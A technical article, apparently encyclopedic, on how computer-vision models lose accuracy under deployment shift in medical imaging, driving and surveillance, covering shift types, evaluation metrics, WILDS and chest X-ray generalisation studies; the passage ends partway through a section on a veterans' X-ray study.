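# Performance drops of vision models under deployment shift in medical imaging, autonomous driving and surveillance

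## What deployment shift is

Deployment shift is a difference between the images a computer-vision model was trained on and the images it processes in use. Vision models learn from examples that people have labelled, such as scans with a diagnosis attached, street scenes with every car outlined, and camera footage in which someone has identified the passers-by. Usually, none of these examples come from the hospital, city or camera network that later runs the model. Images from the new site may show different surroundings, have different colours or come from different machines, and a model that did well on images resembling its training set often does worse on them.

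One example of deployment shift involves a model that looks for breast cancer in lymph nodes. To find out whether a cancer has spread, a surgeon removes the node that stray tumour cells would most likely reach first, a laboratory slices and stains the tissue, and a pathologist examines the slides. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) provides scans of such slides from five Dutch medical centres. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test sets for deployment shift, uses 50 of them, ten per centre, for a classification task. The model predicts whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of a 96 by 96 pixel patch contain any tumour. It is trained on 302,436 patches from three hospitals and then used at a fourth.

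The question there is the same, but the images differ. All five centres stain their slides with haematoxylin and eosin, but their procedures vary, and so do the resulting colours. Three of them had their slides scanned on one machine in Nijmegen, while Utrecht used a Hamamatsu scanner and the fifth centre a Philips one. The patients may differ too. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) report in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that two of the training hospitals have mostly earlier-stage cancers and the third a large share of later-stage ones. Some of that difference probably arises because Litjens and colleagues grouped the slides into artificial patients to cover the range of stages.

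Each hospital in this example is a *domain*: a source of images with its own conditions. A scanner model, a city or a single fixed camera can be a domain as well, and a hospital with two scanners may be better treated as two. Koh and colleagues give the idea a formal shape. Domain $d$ has a fixed distribution $P_d$ over images and labels, and the training data are a mixture of domains with weights $q_d$:

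$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

Sometimes only the proportions change, as when a scanner that supplied a twentieth of the training images supplies half of the images in use. In the tumour example, the new hospital supplied none of the training images. A test on new patches from the three training hospitals is *in-domain*, and a test on patches from the fourth is *out-of-domain*. In WILDS, the in-domain test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so they are about as close to the training data as test data can get. Developers tune their models on the fourth hospital and keep a fifth for the final test. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth because its patches looked least like the rest.

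### What changes in the picture

*Background* is everything in the image except what the model should recognise. A fixed surveillance camera records the same wall and doorway for years, while a camera elsewhere records a different scene. The same pattern is well documented in camera traps, the heat- or motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. Gao and colleagues note that images from one trap share nearly identical backgrounds. On the road, the buildings and plants behind a pedestrian change from city to city. In a chest X-ray, the background includes the letters a technician places beside the patient.

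A change in *style* alters the overall look of an image, such as its colour, brightness, contrast or texture, but not its content. The standard medical example is stain colour. For driverless cars it is lighting, since a street has the same kinds of objects at dusk as at noon. In surveillance, footage changes from colour to grey when a camera switches to infrared after dark.

The third kind of change, which causes *acquisition shift*, is in the *acquisition device*, its settings, its software or the preparation of the sample. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a model trained on research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine and then used in clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. According to *RadEdit* (2023), a change of scanner or protocol can alter resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings, among other things. Acquisition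 shift also occurs when a carmaker mounts a wider lens on next year's cars, or when a shop replaces its cameras with cheaper ones that compress the video more.

These categories overlap. A different stain is an acquisition shift because staining is part of preparing the sample, but it appears in the image as a change of style. The device is a cause, and background and style are the effects that it and the location have on the image.

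### What changes in the statistics

The joint distribution of an image $X$ and its label $Y$ contains everything a model could learn about their relation, and it factors as $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three ways this distribution can change between the source of the training data, $s$, and the target site, $t$.

A change in $P(X)$ alone is *covariate shift*:

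$$P_s(X) \neq P_t(X), \qquad P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X).$$

The model encounters different kinds of images after deployment, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on images of elderly patients and then used on younger patients under the same diagnostic rules.

A change in $P(Y)$ is *label shift*, which medical authors often call prevalence shift:

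$$P_s(Y) \neq P_t(Y), \qquad P_s(X \mid Y) = P_t(X \mid Y).$$

In one kind of deployment shift, a disease looks the same but becomes more or less common, as in an outbreak. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If one patient in ten is sick, half of the flagged patients have the disease. If one in a hundred is sick, only one flagged patient in twelve does, even though the model still flags the same percentages of sick and healthy patients. The same kind of change occurs when a driving model is moved to a city with many more cyclists.

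A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is *concept shift*:

$$P_s(Y \mid X) \neq P_t(Y \mid X), \qquad P_s(X) = P_t(X).$$

In this kind of shift, the same image gets a different label. This can happen when clinical guidelines change or when two hospitals use different grading scales. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for differences in grading scales without assumptions about how they arise; someone may have to recalibrate the labels or annotate part of the data again.

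Where a new scanner belongs is less settled than it looks. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) both name scanners and protocols as causes of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues keep acquisition shift separate. They add a variable $Z$, the patient's real anatomy, and treat the image as an imperfect measurement of it. A new scanner then changes $P(X \mid Z)$. By Bayes' rule,

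$$P(Z \mid X) \propto P(X \mid Z)\,P(Z),$$

so a change in the first factor generally changes what an image implies about the anatomy, and with it $P(Y \mid X)$. Suppose a certain purple means crowded cell nuclei on one laboratory's slides and merely a longer bath in the dye on another's. Two identical patches would then call for different answers, which covariate shift rules out. If, on the other hand, every scanner marks its images so distinctly that no image could have come from two of them, the covariate-shift equation holds, but emptily, because the training data contain nothing about $P(Y \mid X)$ for the new images. "It is only covariate shift" is therefore weak reassurance about a new device.

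Real sites also tend to differ from the training data in several ways at once. In the MRI example, the research volunteers were older than the clinics' patients, so the anatomy differed as well as the scanner. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a change in image characteristics can affect a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. Recalibrating the outputs, the usual simple fix for prevalence shift, assumes that no other shift is present.

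### What the training set lacks

Nobody can inspect $P(X)$ for images directly, so in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe each image by a set of attributes, which are easier to count. One attribute is the label, $y^l$ (tumour or no tumour). Another, $y^a$, might be the hospital, the weather or the camera. They assume that a given combination of attributes produces images in the same way everywhere, and that training and deployment differ only in how often each combination occurs, which leads to three patterns of shift.

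In a *spurious correlation*, the attribute goes with the label in training but not in use. With only these two attributes, some pair of values satisfies

$$p_{\text{train}}(y^l \mid y^a) > p_{\text{train}}(y^l), \qquad\text{while}\qquad p_{\text{test}}(y^l \mid y^a) = p_{\text{test}}(y^l).$$

In *low-data drift*, some value $v$ of the attribute is much rarer in training than in use:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y^a = v) \ll p_{\text{test}}(y^a = v).$$

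*Unseen data shift* is the extreme case of that, in which the value never occurs in training:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y^a = v) = 0, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y^a = v) > 0.$$

Invented examples show how each might look in the three sectors.

| Pattern | Hospital | Road | Camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Most tumour slides came from one scanner | Nearly all cyclists were filmed in sunshine | One camera supplied most of the images of intruders |
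| Low-data drift | A few dozen slides came from the scanner now in daily use | A few minutes of snow, for a city with long winters | One night of infrared footage, for a site watched at night |
| Unseen data shift | A new hospital | A new city | A new camera |

For unseen data shift, Wiles and colleagues also require the training set to contain at least two values of the attribute. If the attribute is the hospital, a model trained on images from two or more hospitals has some chance of learning to ignore it. Training on images from a single hospital gives the model no such chance, so this is a harder case than the definition covers.

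The patterns can also occur together. With only a label and one other attribute, rare and missing values are shifts in $p(y^a)$ and spurious correlation is a shift in $p(y^l \mid y^a)$, so together they can describe any shift in the joint distribution of the two. The tumour classifier has both problems, because the fourth hospital is an unseen value and, according to Gao and colleagues, stain colour correlates with the label in the training set. Stain colour is then a *spurious feature*, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut, a rule that works in-domain and fails elsewhere.

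The test distribution in Wiles and colleagues' scheme makes every combination of attributes equally common, which suits an experiment but doesn't match any real clinic. Their three patterns also leave out concept shift, since the link from attributes to images stays fixed; they treat labelling errors separately, as noise. Still, anyone with a real training set can count its images by label and by site, device or weather in an afternoon to see which pattern to worry about.

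### Data augmentation

One way to add variety to a training set is *data augmentation*, which means training on copies of the images that have been altered, for example by rotating, cropping, brightening, blurring or recolouring them. Castro and colleagues describe it as random, controlled perturbation that yields further plausible examples. The label for a yes-or-no diagnosis stays the same when the image is altered, but in a task such as outlining a tumour, the outline has to be rotated whenever the image is.

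People expect augmentation to help for two reasons. First, labelled images are scarce, especially in medicine, and altered copies provide more training examples. The second reason concerns deployment shift. When each patch is recoloured at random, tumour and healthy tissue both appear in many shades, so colour stops predicting the label. The fourth hospital's shade may also fall within the range the model was trained on. In the terms of Wiles and colleagues, augmentation is meant to supply combinations missing from the training set by imitating the process by which attributes produce images, and how well it works depends on how good the imitation is.

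To help with deployment shift, an alteration to a training image must vary what differs at the new site and keep the label correct. Mirroring a tissue patch does not change its stain, so it does not prepare a model for a difference in staining. A random change of hue leaves the label on a photograph of a lorry correct, but it can turn a red traffic light green while the label is still "red". A *generic augmentation*, one not designed for a particular shift, may meet both conditions at one site and neither at another.

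### The measures

*Accuracy* is the share of images that the model labels correctly. When some classes are rare, accuracy mostly reflects the common ones, so Koh and colleagues score animal recognition by *macro F1*, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of images assigned to a class that actually belong to it, and recall is the share of images belonging to a class that the model assigns to it.

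Medical studies mostly report *sensitivity*, the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and *specificity*, the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) lists recall as a synonym for sensitivity. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the *operating threshold*, the score above which an output counts as positive. The *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

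In segmentation, the model assigns a class to every pixel. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotator assigned to a class, divided by the number that either assigned to it. *Mean intersection over union* averages this over classes. In detection, where the model draws boxes around objects, a box usually counts as correct if its IoU with the annotator's box passes a set limit. *Mean average precision* (mAP) averages precision over the thresholds on the model's confidence, then over classes. Some papers use the name for a different measure, so the definition needs checking in each one. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a well-known cell-segmentation challenge introduced its own "mean average precision" in 2018, which used the formula for IoU in place of precision,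 and that influential later papers copied it.

Camera networks add the task of re-identification, which means taking a picture of a person from one camera, the query, and finding the same person in a gallery of pictures, typically from other cameras. *Rank-1 accuracy* is the share of queries for which the top-ranked gallery picture shows the right person. *CHIRLA* (2025) recommends mAP when several gallery pictures may show that person. In re-identification, mAP averages over queries instead of classes, as the formulas in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Top-View RGB-Depth Camera (TVRID)* (2026) show.

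Face recognition at a gate compares two images and either accepts or rejects them as the same person. The *false match rate* is the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of pairs of the same person that it rejects. A stricter operating threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

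## How to measure a performance drop

A model can score well on any of these measures and still fail at the next site, because the score depends on where the test images came from. Measuring a drop therefore starts with splitting the images into training and test sets.

### Holding out whole domains

Researchers usually make a test set by shuffling all the images and setting some aside. If the images come from four hospitals, all four will appear in both the training and test sets, so the test cannot measure a performance drop at a new hospital. It may also be unfair at the original hospitals, because training and test images can overlap. Koh and colleagues cut the Camelyon17 tumour slides described above into 96-pixel patches at steps of 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their area, and a random split puts many of these neighbours in different sets.

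To measure the drop at new sites, researchers can keep every image from certain hospitals, cameras or cities out of training and test the model on those images. WILDS does this for Camelyon17 and iWildCam. iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, and the model has to name the animal in each one or recognise that the frame is empty.

| Set | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
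| Training | 302,436 patches, three hospitals | 129,809 photographs, 243 cameras |
| In-domain validation | 33,560 patches, same slides | 7,314 photographs, same cameras, other days |
| In-domain test | None | 8,154 photographs, same cameras, other days |
| Out-of-domain validation | 34,904 patches, fourth hospital | 14,961 photographs, 32 new cameras |
| Out-of-domain test | 85,054 patches, fifth hospital | 42,791 photographs, 48 further cameras |

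Camelyon17 has no in-domain test set because, as Koh and colleagues point out, nobody in practice would have labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches. The in-domain test for iWildCam is stricter than a random split, since its photographs were taken on different days from the training photographs and each burst of shots stays within one set.

The baseline in WILDS is ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over the training images. On Camelyon17, it gave 93.2% accuracy on the in-domain patches and 70.3% on patches from the fifth hospital. On iWildCam, macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Plain accuracy on the same photographs fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, because most of them show empty frames or common animals. Accuracy therefore understates the drop for an ecologist looking for rare species.

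Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, so the iWildCam result is a reasonable estimate for a typical new camera. The fifth hospital, however, is a single, deliberately hard case. The same models reached 84.9% at the fourth hospital, but that figure is inflated because the developers used that hospital to decide when to stop training. With so few hospitals, it's worth training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating until each has been left out once.

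WILDS also includes only datasets where the shift caused a large drop. Koh and colleagues left out a driving dataset on which a model that lists the kinds of object in each picture did about as well in new weather and new places as in familiar ones. The benchmark is good evidence that large drops occur, but it can't show how common they are.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 92% on new patients at its training hospitals and 78% at a new hospital, a performance drop of 14 points. A second model, trained on the same number of images from the new hospital, scores 84% there. The second model faced no shift but still scored 8 points below 92%, so those 8 points are due to harder cases at the new hospital, perhaps because its patients have earlier-stage disease. The other 6 points of the drop are due to the shift.

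Write $A_{s \to t}$ for the accuracy of a model trained at $s$ and tested at $t$. Then

$$\underbrace{A_{s\to s} - A_{s\to t}}_{14} = \underbrace{(A_{s\to s} - A_{t\to t})}_{8\ \text{(harder site)}} + \underbrace{(A_{t\to t} - A_{s\to t})}_{6\ \text{(shift)}}.$$

Retraining on local images could recover about 6 points, but recovering the other 8 would require better images, better labels or a better kind of model. A buyer who only wants to know whether the model is good enough needs just the 78% figure.

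Koh and colleagues found an extreme case outside vision, in which shift did not cause the performance gap. A model that predicted whether a pedestrian stopped by the New York police was carrying a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and in some places. Training models specifically on those groups and places did not reduce the gap, as it should have if shift were the cause.

A model can also score higher at a new site because the cases there are easier or the labels are cleaner. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. When they tested one of them, a convolutional network, on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, its average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. They attribute the rise to the Hanoi labels, which were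 a consensus of five radiologists, while the NIH labels were mined from the text of radiology reports. The shift may still have lowered the model's performance, but we can't tell without a comparable model trained in Hanoi.

However, a new site rarely has enough labelled images to train a comparable model. If the local training set is small, the 84% in the example comes out too low, and so does the estimated share of the drop due to shift. None of the WILDS datasets allowed the full comparison. For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This suggests that shift caused about 12 points of the drop, and the true figure is probably higher because one slide provides little training data. The estimate is rough, though, because the spread between their training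 runs implies a standard error of nearly 4 points on the difference.

### Ranking and thresholded decisions

A model's AUC can drop without its sensitivity dropping, and vice versa. In an invented example, a model gives ten patients at each of two hospitals a score from 0 to 100 and flags anyone who scores 60 or more.

| | Scores of diseased patients | Scores of healthy patients | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
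|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 95, 85, 75, 65, 45 | 55, 40, 38, 35, 31 | 0.96 | 80% | 100% |
| New hospital | 65, 55, 45, 35, 15 | 25, 10, 8, 5, 1 | 0.96 | 20% | 100% |

Every score at the new hospital is 30 points lower. The diseased patient still scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, so the AUC is the same. But only one diseased patient now reaches the operating threshold of 60. Lowering the threshold to 30 would restore sensitivity to 80% with no false alarms.

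The same holds for any strictly increasing function $g$ applied to the scores. A diseased patient's score $S^+$ exceeds a healthy patient's score $S^-$ exactly when $g(S^+)$ exceeds $g(S^-)$, so the AUC does not change. Sensitivity at threshold $t$ becomes $P(g(S^+) \geq t)$, which can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on $g$.

Chapagai and colleagues tested their convolutional network at Stanford, using thresholds tuned on NIH data. Its sensitivity for oedema, fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8% (one case out of 121), while the AUC for oedema stayed above 0.82. But the sensitivity of their other model, a vision transformer, rose from 49.5% to 70.0% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, so lowering every threshold by the same amount would have been the wrong fix.

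*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a milder example from 13 hospitals in Thailand. The model had an AUC of 0.983 for atelectasis but detected only 66.9% of cases at its original threshold.

In *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*, Nazim-E-Alam (2026) trained and first tested a pneumonia model on 5,824 children's X-rays from Guangzhou, China, then tested it unchanged on X-rays from Bangladesh and Vietnam.

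| Test data | AUC | Sensitivity at the original threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | 0.976 | 95.1% |
| Bangladesh | 0.798 | 6.2% |
| Vietnam | 0.742 | 0% |

Sensitivity fell sharply, but the model's ranking had also worsened considerably, so a new threshold could recover only part of the loss. The original threshold was also extreme, at 0.9999728 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a summary of the study by the medical-software company PYCAD. PYCAD reports that a looser threshold, also set on the Guangzhou data, gave a sensitivity of 69.0% in Bangladesh and 15.9% in Vietnam.

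Nazim-E-Alam then used 163 labelled X-rays from Bangladesh for Platt recalibration, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert the model's scores into probabilities. The curve keeps the scores in order, so the AUC did not change. Sensitivity rose to 88.3%, but specificity was only 47.9% and the model flagged 78.5% of the X-rays. These figures imply that about 73% of the children in the test had pneumonia, far more than in most clinics. If one child in ten had it, the same model would flag 56% of children, and five out of six of those flagged would not have pneumonia.

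A fixed threshold can give similar sensitivity across datasets. In *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022), a threshold of 0.7 gave a sensitivity between 45% and 52% on all four test datasets. Nobody can tell from the AUC whether a threshold will hold up on new data, so a report should include both the AUC and the results at the fixed threshold, along with the threshold itself and the data used to set it.

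### Intervals, repeated training and model selection

The Thai figure of 66.9% is based on 118 cases of atelectasis. By the usual formula, its 95% interval runs from about 58% to 75%, and it would be wider if cases from the same hospital resembled one another. For scores with no simple formula, Chapagai and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew patients at random with replacement, recalculated the score, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how much it varied. They drew patients rather than individual X-rays, where they could identify them, because two X-rays of one person carry less information than X-rays of two people.

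This kind of interval accounts for random variation in which patients were sampled, but not for random variation in training. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs with identical settings produce different models. Koh and colleagues trained ten models on Camelyon17 with the same settings, and the models' accuracies at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The standard error of the average is about 2 points, which is the right figure for comparing two training methods. But a hospital installs one model, and its accuracy could easily be 6 points from the average.

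The measured drop can also depend on which data developers use to choose the final model. They usually try several settings, save the model at several stages of training and keep the version that does best on the validation images. Koh and colleagues chose models twice, once using validation images from the training domains and once using images from new domains.

| Dataset and measure | Validation images from | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Drop |
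|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | Training hospitals | 98.7 (0.1) | 65.8 (4.9) | 32.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | Fourth hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) | 22.9 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | Training cameras | 47.2 (2.0) | 29.8 (0.6) | 17.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | New cameras | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 16.0 |

With the same slides and training method, the measured drop on Camelyon17 is either 33 or 23 points, depending on which validation images are used. More than half of the difference comes from a lower score at the hospitals in the training data, so the smaller drop overstates the improvement at new hospitals. Koh and colleagues prefer validation images from new domains, which worked at least as well on their data, but they note that an earlier comparison on other datasets found the reverse.

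Test-site data should not be used to choose anything, including the threshold. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) treats a threshold picked on test images as an oracle, useful only for measuring how much performance is lost with a transferred threshold. The validation set must also be large enough to pick a threshold reliably. The dataset of children's X-rays in that study comes with an official validation set of 16 images, eight of them with pneumonia. Sensitivity on eight cases changes in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so a threshold picked on them is close to arbitrary.

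### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's out-of-domain accuracy against its in-domain accuracy. For many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line, usually well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. On satellite photographs from later years, the line accounts for 98% of the variation between 162 models. Training a model longer or on more data almost always moves it along the line.

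The axes of these plots are not plain percentages. Miller and colleagues use the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the range near 0% and 100%. The line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{out}}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{in}}) + c.$$

They offer a toy model of why this might happen. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds, and a classifier draws a flat boundary between them. $\Phi^{-1}$ of its accuracy is the number of standard deviations between the centre of a cloud and the boundary. Suppose the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$. This multiplies the number of standard deviations by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier, so all of them lie on a line with that slope. The shift may also push the clouds in a random direction, but with many dimensions this push will almost surely have little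 effect on any given classifier.

With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a model with 97.7% in-domain accuracy gets 91.9% out-of-domain, and a model with 84.1% gets 75.8%. The drops are 5.8 and 8.3 points, although the shift affected both models in the same way. A smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust than another.

*Effective robustness*, from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), corrects for this. If $\beta(a_{\text{in}})$ is the out-of-domain accuracy that the line predicts, the effective robustness of a model is

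$$\rho = a_{\text{out}} - \beta(a_{\text{in}}),$$

its height above the line. Take an invented line that predicts 70% for models with 90% in-domain accuracy and 77% for models with 94%. A model that scores 94% and 77% is better at the new site than one with 90% and 70%, but its effective robustness is zero. A model with 90% and 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points.

A training method can raise a model's effective robustness and still make it less accurate at the new site, so effective robustness alone doesn't show that the method is worth using. Suppose a method takes the model from 90% accuracy at the original site and 70% at the new one to 80% and 62%. The line predicts 58% at the new site, so effective robustness is now 4 points, but accuracy there has fallen by 8 points. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* adds *relative robustness*, the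 change in out-of-domain accuracy the method causes, and requires both measures to be positive. Few of the 204 models it tested met that standard.

When models follow the line, the best one in-domain is usually also the best at the new site, which makes it easy to choose a model. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a related line to estimate the drop without labels. The Camelyon17 tumour data are one of the exceptions to the line. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-domain accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the fifth hospital. Averaging each model over ten runs did not remove the scatter, and strong augmentation only partly reduced it. On iWildCam, networks first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, follow a different line from networks trained from scratch.

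The toy model fits one other exception fairly well. In the model, the line holds only if the shift scales the spread of the data equally in every direction, which ordinary random noise does not do. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to small photographs, the line explained 44% of the variation between models, compared with 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs.

Higher in-domain accuracy can also go with lower out-of-domain accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many features irrelevant to the task, can cause this. Roughly, a model can fit the wrong labels by using the irrelevant features, which does little harm to its accuracy until those features change. Hospital data with labels mined from reports could plausibly meet both conditions.

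*Data Curation Matters* (2025), which concerns tabular data, warns that accuracy may be too insensitive when a shift comes with class imbalance, and plots macro F1 instead. Nazim-E-Alam compared three versions of the pneumonia model. The version with the highest AUC in Guangzhou scored 0.977 there and 0.766 in Bangladesh. Another version, trained with MixStyle, which blends the style statistics of different training images, scored 0.966 in Guangzhou and 0.789 in Bangladesh. With only one training run per version, such a small reversal in ranking could be luck.

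## Medical imaging: drops between hospitals and patient populations

When a diagnostic model moves to another hospital, the patients, the machines and the wording of radiology reports usually all change together. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues made one of the first attempts to measure how this affects performance in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia using NIH images, Mount Sinai images, or both. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai data by patient, so nobody's X-rays appeared in both training and test sets, and kept all the Indiana images for external validation. They measured performance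 by AUC.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The table allows five comparisons between a model's in-domain score and its score at a hospital system not in its training data. Three showed a statistically significant drop: NIH to Mount Sinai, Mount Sinai to NIH, and the pooled model to Indiana. The models trained on NIH or Mount Sinai data alone showed no significant drop at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% interval for the NIH model's AUC there is 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with anything from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.06.

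The NIH model lost 5.5 points at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model lost 8.5 points at NIH. However, the NIH model fell further short of the locally trained model, scoring 10.7 points less at Mount Sinai, compared with 3.3 points less for the Mount Sinai model at NIH. NIH seems to be the harder test, perhaps because of its labels, which would explain much of the Mount Sinai model's drop there without shift. The comparison is rough because the Mount Sinai training set had fewer images but far more cases of pneumonia.

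### Prevalence as a shortcut

The pooled model had the largest drop, from 0.931 in-domain to 0.815 at Indiana, though 0.815 was still the best score there. Its in-domain score was inflated. When Zech and colleagues tested the model on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

The difference in pneumonia prevalence between the hospitals inflates the AUC. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. If the test set had the same proportions, then in about 73% of the pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues ranked the patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone, ignoring the images, and got an AUC of 0.861.

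A network trained to identify the hospital system from the X-ray was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient were strong clues, but on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so even within one hospital, a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

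A network can recognise a hospital, but a pneumonia model doesn't necessarily do so. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
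| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When disease prevalence was equal at the two training hospitals, the model did about as well at Indiana as in-domain, even though the hospitals' images differed as much as in the other training sets. The two scores diverged only when the hospital predicted the disease. This experiment separates the effect of prevalence from that of image differences more cleanly than any other chest X-ray study here. The evidence that the shortcut also lowered the score at Indiana is weaker, because each AUC there has a confidence interval about 15 to 20 points wide.

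In the original data, the recorded prevalence of pneumonia depends partly on the patients and partly on the labelling. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

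### How often performance drops

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies and compared internal and external scores for 86 algorithms published between January 2015 and April 2021. Of the 86, 70 (81%) did worse on external data. Scores fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 86 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

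Ridley reports in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* that performance changed little for 40 of the 86 algorithms (46.5%) and rose by 0.05 or more for four. The external datasets were usually smaller than the development datasets, so some of these changes are noise, but noise alone would produce about as many rises as drops.

Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the change. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes them as saying that neither the size of the development dataset nor its number of institutions had a statistically significant effect on external performance. Training on more hospitals may still help, because the review compares algorithms for different organs, diseases and types of scan, and these differences could easily hide a moderate benefit. In the pneumonia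 study, the model trained on two hospitals had the highest score at the third. But the study also suggests that adding a hospital with a very different disease rate may help less than expected, because it gives the model a new shortcut.

Yu and colleagues traced the largest rise in performance to a public breast-ultrasound dataset with very straightforward examples.

The meta-analysis *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a smaller gap. Its pooled AUC was 0.93 for 15 studies with internal validation and 0.90 for eight with external validation. Sensitivity was 89% in the internal group and 83% in the external group, where specificity was slightly higher. Because the two groups contain different studies, the gap reflects differences between models and tasks as well as the effect of a new site.

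### Later chest X-ray studies

A model can also keep most of its performance in a very different population. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2025) tested a network on 259,361 X-rays from Veterans Health Administration outpatients in Boston. The network had been trained on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays from inpatients at a hospital in the same city. About 93% of the veterans were men, compared with 52% of the MIMIC patients.

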